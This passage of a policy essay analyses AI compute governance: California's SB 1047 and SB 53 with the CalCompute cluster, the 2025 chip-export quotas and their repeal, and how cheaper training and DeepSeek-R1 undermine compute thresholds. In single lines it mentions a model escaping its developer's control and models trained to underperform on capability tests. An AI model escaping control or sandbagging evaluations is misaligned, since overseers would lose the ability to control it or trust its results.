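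The votes don't show whether CalCompute affected support for SB 1047, because legislators never voted on the bill without it. The bill included the cluster when it passed 32–1 in May and a weaker version of it when it passed 30–9 in August. Devon Mathis, a Republican who voted yes in the Assembly, talked about making Big Tech follow some rule and about protecting the power grid and water systems.

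SB 53, a bill from the following year, offers a partial comparison. When California's Senate Judiciary Committee considered an early version, it contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections. Nobody registered timely opposition, and the bill had already passed another committee 13 to 0. The cluster was evidently easy to support on its own, so the fight over SB 1047 was about the safety rules. Many legislators could like CalCompute without seeing it as a reason to accept those rules.

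Researchers might have been more receptive to a funded cluster. In 2024 they were asked to accept legal changes in return for a report that the state might never pay for, and their rejection of that offer does not show that they would have rejected thousands of working chips. Some of CalCompute's supporters did not think it had been a prominent part of the bargain. In CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, wrote that CalCompute had been "hidden in the bill" and urged lawmakers to revive it despite the veto.

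## Country quotas for AI chips, 2025

In January 2025, the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let countries outside a small circle of allies buy advanced American AI chips up to a quota. The rule was meant to keep frontier training in the United States and those allied countries. Exporters had until May 15 to comply, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before that deadline, so the quotas were never enforced.

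### Who could buy how many chips

The United States had barred exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, required a licence to export them to any country. How easily a buyer could get a licence, or avoid needing one, depended on the country.

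Companies from 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, needed no licence if they promised not to pass the chips on to outsiders. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed under a near-total ban, as did Macau. All other countries, including India, Switzerland, Malaysia, Israel and Poland, were in a middle group with limits on quantity.

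The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set those limits in "total processing performance", or TPP. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,830. Dividing the limits by that figure converts them into H100-equivalents:

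national quota: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900

small-order exemption: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 1,700

| Route for the middle group | Who shared the limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | One owner, each calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National quota | All other unvalidated buyers in a country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Doubled quota | The same buyers, if their government signed an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
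| National validated user, end of 2025 | One approved company in one country | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated user, 2027 | One approved company in one country | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Small orders did not count towards the quota. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), weaker chips such as the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, did not count either.

The national quota was generous for a government equipping its universities but small for a company planning a frontier cluster. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) estimates that a quota of H100s would have cost roughly $1.25 billion. The quota was about ten times the initial capacity of the NAIRR pilot. South Korea, which was exempt, bought 13,136 GPUs for its public programme later that year. Even if all of them had been B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, they would have used only about 60% of one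 quota. But xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had opened in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, twice what a middle-group country without special status could buy in three years.

A country's full quota of 50,000 H100s was still enough to train a very large model. If one buyer had obtained them all and run them at 40% utilisation, they would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. The chips in a single small order, running for a year, would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

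The quota was set in total processing performance (TPP), so as chips improved, it would allow fewer of them but the same total computing power. Harithas warned that it would shrink from 50,000 H100s to about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 of the still newer GB300s. The main problem for the middle group was that everyone else's computing power would grow. If world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a country stuck at its quota would lose about 70% of its share every year.

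### Whose data centres they would be

Companies needed "validated" status to obtain larger amounts, and the terms differed between allied companies and others. An American or allied cloud company could apply once and then build almost anywhere. It could put up to 7% of its AI computing in any one middle-group country and up to 25% in all of them together, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this would likely amount to hundreds of thousands of chips.

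A company from the middle group had to apply separately for each country. Four federal departments would review its security and its ties to China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the company also had to promise not to use the chips for human rights violations such as mass surveillance. Carnegie named the Emirati company G42 as a likely applicant. BIS set the limits for companies in this group to keep their clusters about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models.

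A middle-group government that wanted a lot of computing power quickly would have found it easiest to invite Microsoft or Google to build there. That would have helped local users, but not a government worried about depending on foreign companies.

The rule also required developers to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials would normally refuse one for buyers outside the allied group. This applied even to foreign models if they were trained on chips made with American technology. People everywhere could still use such models over the internet.

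BIS exempted open-weight models, judging that for now the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since a thief could download the open model instead. The control would therefore have loosened every time someone published a stronger open model. Harithas expected the exemption for open models to push middle-group countries towards using them, and so towards Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which were releasing many of the best ones.

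### The case for covering the whole world

China was the main concern, but Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls. BIS concluded that a worldwide licence requirement was the most effective response, because it would let officials examine any risky sale and see where large numbers of chips were going.

BIS argued, as supporters of licensing had in 2023, that nobody can recall model weights once they are copied. It wanted each generation of models to spread in stages, so officials could study the dangers and developers could build safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters reached other countries.

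The rule slowed the spread of dangerous capabilities but not their development, so it offered little to people who feared frontier AI itself. An American company could train a model of any size without a test or permit, as long as it kept the model secure.

The rule also had an openly competitive purpose. BIS wrote that national security required American leadership in AI. According to Defense One (2025), a senior White House official told reporters that American models were six to 18 months ahead of China's and that every minute counted. A government in the middle group could reasonably suspect that Washington wanted to stay ahead of it too, especially because the limits on validated companies were designed to keep them a year behind.

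### A limit that most countries would never reach

The White House answered complaints about the quotas by pointing to the exemption for small orders. It said the overwhelming majority of chip orders, particularly those from universities, hospitals and research organisations, were for fewer than 1,700 GPUs. Buyers placing these small orders would only have to notify the government or have the seller do so.

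The quota would probably have mattered soon only to a few countries with large plans, such as India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data centre industry by 2026. Lehdonvirta and colleagues had found GPUs for rent in only one African country in 2023. According to Harithas, the United States and the 18 allied countries had more than three quarters of the world's AI data centre capacity.

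Yet some of the clearest protests came from governments unlikely to reach the limit. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 EU members in the middle group, including Poland, Austria, Portugal and the three Baltic states. Two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" (De La Feld, 2025). They wanted the whole EU to be able to buy chips without limits.

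In the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the Baltic governments objected that the rule could divide the EU's single market and undermine their AI industries. For Estonia, a full quota of H100s would have cost about 3% of a year's national output. Estonia is unlikely to have planned to buy more than its quota by 2027.

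The Baltic states objected partly for commercial reasons. An investor choosing between Finland and Estonia might prefer Finland, where a data centre could keep growing without a licence. The grouping also reflected how much the United States trusted each country. Harithas suggested that the US government had left out Poland and the Baltic states because it doubted their ability to enforce export controls. These countries had strongly supported US security policy and counted themselves among America's closest friends, so they found the apparent distrust hard to accept however many chips they could buy.

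Harithas also responded to the point about small orders, arguing that telling a country it would never have competed at the frontier is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the result as a two-tiered world order in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest.

The rule was also weaker than earlier hybrid packages because it gave some countries only a new restriction, which I think explains much of the anger. India, Poland and Switzerland had been able to buy American AI chips without a licence, so permission to buy 50,000 gave them nothing new. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had needed licences since 2023, so a predictable quota and a route to validated status might have been an improvement for them. No country received money or hardware under the rule.

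The US government also had sole control over the size of the quota. BIS planned to review it every year and had set no figure for the period after 2027. Even a country well below the limit could have reason to worry about building an industry on chips that another government might later withhold.

Nvidia, which wanted to sell as many chips as possible, denounced the rule as "sweeping overreach". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a think tank, supported the rule's security aims and warned that even a short pause could bring a rush of stockpiling and smuggling. But it also reported substantial concern among partner countries about the rule's complexity, and urged officials not to write controls they lacked the capacity to enforce.

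### From quotas to case-by-case deals

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. The same day, it issued three documents on the use of American chips to train AI models, ways to prevent diversion, and the legal risks of dealing in advanced Chinese chips, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Industry and American allies had protested before the decision, though the new administration had its own reasons to discard a Biden policy.

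The announcement left the rule on the books, but for 18 months BIS declined to enforce its controls on destinations. An older requirement stayed in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explained that a company with its headquarters in China or another embargoed country still needed a licence wherever it operated. This requirement covered a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Poland but not a Polish firm.

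The administration now preferred to negotiate with individual buyers. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which by Harithas's conversion is more than two and a half times one country's quota. Senator Tom Cotton proposed a different check on smuggling in his Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.

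The United States also loosened its controls on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the company's best. The conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) limited sales of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Sellers also had to have every shipment tested by a laboratory, and buyers had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

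Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by that January, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock, so the orders do not show how many chips arrived. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the orders equaled about 40 of the quotas that Biden had offered to countries such as India and Poland. The US government was prepared to consider far larger sales to China than those quotas allowed, a year after it had told friendly governments that security required a limit meant to contain China.

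### The rules that apply in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, on November 19, 2026. The same regulation created new restrictions to stop companies from avoiding the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

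Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The limit applies anywhere in the world, and linked data centres count as one. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

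The regulation also restored licence requirements for countries that the 2023 controls had covered. It extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sold there would end up in China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) also reported the five additions.

| Buyer | Under the January 2025 rule | In December 2026 |
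|---|---|---|
| A company from Poland, Switzerland or India, buying for use at home | National quota, unless the order was small or the company validated | No quota and no licence based on location |
| A local company in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | The same quota | A licence for advanced chips |
| An American company building in those five countries | Its own, larger limits once validated | Exempt from the new country licence, with reporting by the seller |
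| A data centre in any of these countries with large Chinese customers | Security conditions and limits on the buyer | A licence once those customers use more than 12 million TPP |

No smaller country has a national quota any more, and most have more freedom to buy than the Diffusion Rule would have given them. The five newly listed countries have less certainty, because under a quota buyers at least knew how much they could expect officials to approve. The new exemption also favours American companies, which is the feature of the old rule that made dependence worse. A Malaysian company needs Washington's permission to install advanced chips in Johor, but an American company can install the same chips next door without the new licence.

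## Cheaper training and the search for a stable line, 2025 to 2026

The licensing plans of 2023, SB 1047 and the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights all used training compute to separate potentially dangerous systems from other systems. Supporters expected a high compute threshold to affect only a few companies, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that these companies start frontier training runs only once or twice a year. A hybrid package needs the threshold to remain stable. If dangerous capabilities appear below it, the restriction fails, and if the government lowers it to cover them, it breaks its promise to universities and small developers.

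### How capability gets below a fixed line

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute, through better data, model designs or training methods. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, followed open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard. Within two years the best scores rose from about 39% to 77%. The effect on a threshold is easy to write down:

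compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ gᵗ

Here g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If g were 2, for illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take an eighth as much, 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after three years, while the figure in the law would still be 10²⁶.

Distillation can work faster because it reuses training that has already been done. A developer collects answers from a large model, called the teacher, and trains a smaller model on them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) quotes a recital of the EU's AI Act under which developers should count the compute used to generate such synthetic data. The recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher. Fine-tuning an existing model also takes little compute, typically less than 1% of that used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance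 of AI Compute* (2026).

A developer can also leave the model as it is and use more compute each time it runs. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. OpenAI designed o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had more time. This extra compute does not count as training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold could use it to match models above the threshold. The gains level off, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might be unable to use most of it. Counting this compute toward the threshold would be awkward, because the total would depend on what each customer asked the model to do.

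Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run are equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute. On those figures, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Governments also get less warning of advances. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that when companies improved their models mainly by building bigger clusters, officials could watch the clusters and roughly predict the next advance.

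A fixed compute threshold can bring more developers under the rules every year, because hardware prices are falling and budgets are rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. The same threshold can also miss a growing number of capable small models.

### DeepSeek-R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published results for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six.

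Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates the training compute from DeepSeek's technical papers. R1 was built from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to problems, adding roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP and possibly twice as much. The total of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP was 40% of the European threshold and 4% of the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order, which Trump revoked on the day R1 came out.

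One of the last steps took very little compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning samples from a version that had already been through reinforcement learning. If the examples averaged 8,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, two passes over them took around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the total. Anyone with a good base model and a supply of worked answers could do something similar.

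The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the base model's training at 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Many people suspected that DeepSeek was hiding its real costs, but Epoch AI found this implausible because the reported hours fit the model's design and if anything looked high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to estimate V3's training compute at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The $5.6 million covers one training run and excludes salaries and experiments.

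*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on better chips and performed about as well or worse. Epoch AI attributes V3's lead over an older, smaller Llama model to algorithmic progress.

R1 made it hard to argue that every model below the legal thresholds was far from the frontier, but it did not show that compute had stopped mattering. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A richer company can use the same efficient methods on far more hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in a year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that such a gap makes it harder for the companies with less compute to run experiments, train bigger models and serve users. Training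 compute is still a fair guide to who is ahead, but a much worse guide to who has reached a particular capability, which is what regulators need to know to apply a safety rule.

European law partly addresses this problem. The Commission can classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users and the quality of its training data. This makes the restriction harder to escape by using less compute, but it also means that developers below the threshold can't be certain they are exempt.

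Countries that rely on open weights because they lack training chips had reason to welcome R1. Gomes notes that running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 became over 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. The cost of training did not fall nearly as fast, so these countries still depended on others choosing to publish their models' weights.

### What a public cluster could train

Take a public cluster of 5,000 H100-class chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation:

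5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

Dividing a threshold by that speed gives the time one project would need to reach it using the whole machine. For 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 5 million seconds, or 58 days.

The example's size is realistic. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes a British public supercomputer near Bristol, designed with 5,448 chips of this class. That machine would need about 7% less time than the example. Switzerland's Alps is larger, with 10,752 such chips according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). It has already trained a large open model, so its practical speed is known.

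That model is Apertus. Its biggest version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) estimates the training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives a realistic schedule of about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. That schedule implies that each chip's useful training speed averages about 21% of its peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the same job would take 48 days. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the next version's 70-billion-parameter model ran at 20% to 33% of peak, and that interruptions cut the effective rate by roughly another 30%.

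| Training compute | Example cluster, 5,000 chips at 40% | Alps, 10,752 chips at 40% | Alps at 21%, as for Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 83 minutes | 39 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 days | 3 days | 5 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 58 days | 27 days | 52 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 579 days | 272 days | 518 days |

South Korean and New York law set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which hardly affects a cluster like this because no public operator would give one team the whole machine for the 19 months needed to reach it. A national project with priority on the cluster for two months could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and training Apertus took two-thirds of that amount. Some treaty designs propose limits of 10²⁴ or even 10²² FLOP. The example cluster would pass the first in six days and the second in 83 minutes.

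Most users get only a small share of a public machine. A team with 1% of the example cluster, or 50 chips, would need 579 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but less than six days to reach 10²². With a threshold of 10²⁴, the regulator would deal with a few flagship projects, but with a threshold of 10²², ordinary research groups would need clearance and the regulator would also have to monitor the subsidised cluster.

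But people who fear dangerous AI also have reason to worry about the cluster. With engineers as good as DeepSeek's, it could repeat R1's training run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 579 days to train now could be matched three years from now in 72 days on the same chips.

### Harm that needs very little compute

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examined much smaller models. Puri downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and averaged each model's scores on six tests. For each date, Puri took the models that beat a given average and found the size that a quarter of them did not exceed. For an average score of 35%, that size fell roughly tenfold in a year. The best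 model on the leaderboard scored 52%.

A smaller model does not always take less compute to train. Under the standard formula, a model with a tenth of the parameters needs just as much compute if it trains on ten times as much text. Puri's result therefore shows that a given score became much easier to get on modest hardware, but it is weaker evidence about the training compute that legal thresholds count.

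Puri then estimated how much compute someone would need to run several kinds of online fraud, manipulation and disinformation campaign with small open models. Puri based the scale of each campaign on past cases, ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for work the simulations had left out. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware or a few older chips that export controls do not cover.

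For comparison, the study measured five ordinary workloads. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and training a recommendation engine, the kind of system that chooses which advertisements people see, took between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹. The other three were object recognition for driverless cars, call-centre transcription and company email filtering. Puri writes that all five needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. The study's figures support this better for the proteins and the recommendation engine than for the call centre and the email filter, which appear to have needed less compute than some of the campaigns.

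Even so, the comparison suggests that lowering the line would be a poor way to stop such misuse. The example cluster performs 10¹⁸ FLOP in half a second. A limit on computing low enough to interfere with the campaigns would have to be thousands of times below 10²² FLOP, and lowering it that far would restrict the biology laboratory and the advertising company before it affected the campaigns. Those users are also the easiest to regulate, because they have accounts, contracts and a reputation to lose, while a fraudster with a downloaded model and a desktop computer doesn't report to anybody. Lowering the threshold for training new models would not help much either, since people already have copies of the old ones.

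The study has several limitations, most of which Puri acknowledges. Developers may have tuned their models to do well on the leaderboard's tests, which would exaggerate small models' progress. Puri simulated the campaigns' computing without running the campaigns. Puri also assumed the campaigns would use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and it is not fully proven that such models can carry out all of them. Compute limits could still reduce harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance.

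Puri also did not simulate the mass-casualty attacks that most worry supporters of thresholds. The study is good evidence that not everything below the threshold is harmless, but it does not show whether the worst dangers are concentrated above it.

### Hooker's case and the reply

Hooker predicted much of the trouble six months before R1. Bigger models did not reliably beat smaller ones. Aya 23, for example, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Researchers could predict fairly well how a model's error in guessing the next word would fall with more compute, but not which abilities would appear. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and almost no model then in use exceeded either threshold. A regulator with few technical staff would therefore be preparing for future systems and leaving existing ones unexamined.

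Hooker also objected that the laws left the rules for counting compute vague. The base model of R1 shows how much those rules can matter. Counting only the 37 billion parameters used for each token puts its training compute at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting all 671 billion puts it at 6 × 10²⁵, six times the European threshold. The chips never did most of the arithmetic included in the higher figure.

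Hooker also argues that a single compute threshold penalises developers who try to reach more of the world, because a model needs more compute for each language it adds. Apertus, a model built for many languages, was already close to the European threshold. An English-only model of similar quality would have been further below it.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but misunderstood what the thresholds were for. They agree that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk and think it should serve only as a first filter, to select a few models for closer inspection. The safeguards a developer needs should then depend on tests of what those models can do, and a developer whose model turns out to be safe should be able to drop precautions. Compute works as a first filter because a company can estimate it before training starts and a cloud provider can check it.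 They add that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Rules against hiring discrimination, for example, should apply to systems of any size.

This argument supports a duty to report, because if the filter selects a harmless model, the developer only has to do some unnecessary paperwork, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues. It gives little support to a compute cap, under which the decision rests on a crude proxy and no second stage can correct a mistake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same distinction and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) nevertheless includes caps among the limits it would build into chips. A university whose harmless project exceeded such a cap could only ask for different hardware.

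R1 gives each side some support. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and Epoch AI found that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients step by step during 2024. But Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only the main training run because later stages usually added about 1%, whereas reinforcement learning added about 20% to R1's total. They described a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the range that includes R1, as very cautious because models of that size were below the frontier of the time.

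### Moving the line or replacing it

| Trigger for the rules | Advantage over a fixed line | Effect on academics | Effect on small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold that falls over time | Keeps covering the same capability as training gets cheaper | Large projects on public clusters come under the rules | More of them come under the rules each year |
| The top 5% to 10% of each year's models | Always covers some models already in use | Depends on whether regulators rank specialised fields separately | One very good model can bring duties |
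| Capability tests | Can find a dangerous small model and clear a harmless large one | Testing costs money and staff, unless the state provides them | The same costs, and uncertainty until the results are in |
| The developer's spending | Covers everything a large company does | Almost all are exempt | Exempt, even if a model is dangerous |

Lowering the threshold is the obvious response to algorithmic progress, and the AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without a new law. If the threshold fell as fast as training became more efficient, it would continue to mark the same capability. But the rules would spread to start-ups and academics, as with the falling threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023. Heim and Koessler therefore also discuss raising the threshold, either to spare those developers or because society has become better at defending itself. Someone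 who fears a particular capability wants the threshold lowered, while a university wants it kept or raised. No schedule can satisfy both unless the capability turns out to be less dangerous than people feared.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked by several measures of risk and not by compute alone. The EU defines its poverty line in a similar way, as 60% of the median income. Hooker's approach would keep the regulator's workload roughly in proportion to the number of models, but regulators would examine the top models even in a year when all were harmless, and would skip a dangerous one ranked just below the cutoff. Hooker also suggests comparing models within their own field. This could put a university's work at the top of the ranking in biology, where models need much less compute.

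Testing for dangerous capabilities comes closest to what safety advocates care about. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to have a federal testing centre define frontier models on this basis. The tests are still immature. It's hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a dishonest developer can train a model to do badly on the tests on purpose. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so regulators can't use test results to decide who needs to take precautions during training. A thorough evaluation might also cost a small laboratory more than the model. A public cluster could help by offering free testing along with computing time, which would be a more useful subsidy than chips alone.

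*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) identifies a worse problem with capability triggers, which is that companies have a reason not to look for dangers if finding one brings them under the law. The paper proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. Its illustrative rule applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The rule would cover o1-mini, a small model that was strong at coding and mathematics but almost certainly below 10²⁶ FLOP, because OpenAI made it. It could also address risks that FLOP counts don't reveal, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a thief stealing a valuable algorithm.

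Of the alternatives, this one favors the access camp most. Isambard-AI was expected to cost a little over £300 million across five or six years, so even the university running it would fall far below $1 billion a year. The exemption would also still work as algorithms improve, because a research group that found a more efficient method would not have to spend more.

The same feature limits how much the rule can do for safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the models. That was reasonable when matching those companies was very expensive, but R1 made it less certain. A university group with the right engineers and full use of Isambard-AI could repeat R1's training in about three weeks, and it would have no obligations under a spending rule.

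## SB 53 and public computing as a political concession, 2025 to 2026

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, about three months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Newsom signed it that September. The law requires the largest developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. It also revives CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 1047. By December 2026 the disclosure duties had been in force for almost a year, but the state had not funded the cluster or even a study of how to build it.

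### A bill that started with the cluster

The March 2025 version of SB 53 contained only two measures, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. One set up a consortium to design CalCompute. The other protected whistleblowers at any company that had used at least $100 million of computing to train a model. Such a company could not punish an employee for warning the Attorney General that its work might kill or seriously injure more than 100 people. The bill did not yet require developers to publish safety plans or report accidents when the Senate passed it 37 to 0.

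After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a working group on frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and stronger protection for whistleblowers, but it endorsed no particular bill. That summer Wiener added new duties for AI developers to SB 53, drawing on several of the report's recommendations. The amended bill still met little resistance in the Assembly's committees. The floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) records votes of 12 to 0, 10 to 0 and 11 to 1, with eight members not voting across the three.

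In 2024 Wiener offered the popular measures and the unpopular rules together, as a sponsor normally would if he wanted the first to win support for the second. In 2025 he got the popular measures through the Senate and added the rules later. He may have done this to avoid opposition, since companies had little reason to organise against a public computing cluster and some employment protections. Or he may have been waiting for the working group, because Newsom was more likely to sign a bill based on a report he had commissioned.

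### What the signed law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer". A smaller frontier developer has to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents.

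SB 53 places most of its duties on the large developers. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must follow the framework and review it every year. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of risks from models it uses internally.

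The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

Each company decides most of what its framework contains. A developer breaks no rule by following a lax framework, but it must publish the framework on its website, where customers and journalists can read it.

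SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay below it by moving work to the later stages. A university laboratory that spends $2 million fine-tuning a company's open model would be exempt on the most natural reading, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or plan to use, more computing than the threshold. The company that trained the original model can publish its weights, since the law does not prohibit any release.

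| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in revenue |
| Before release | Test the model, take reasonable care, and withhold it if an unreasonable risk remains | Publish a summary of the risk assessments |
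| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No duties |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute | $1 million |
| CalCompute | A consortium designs it if a budget provides money | The same |

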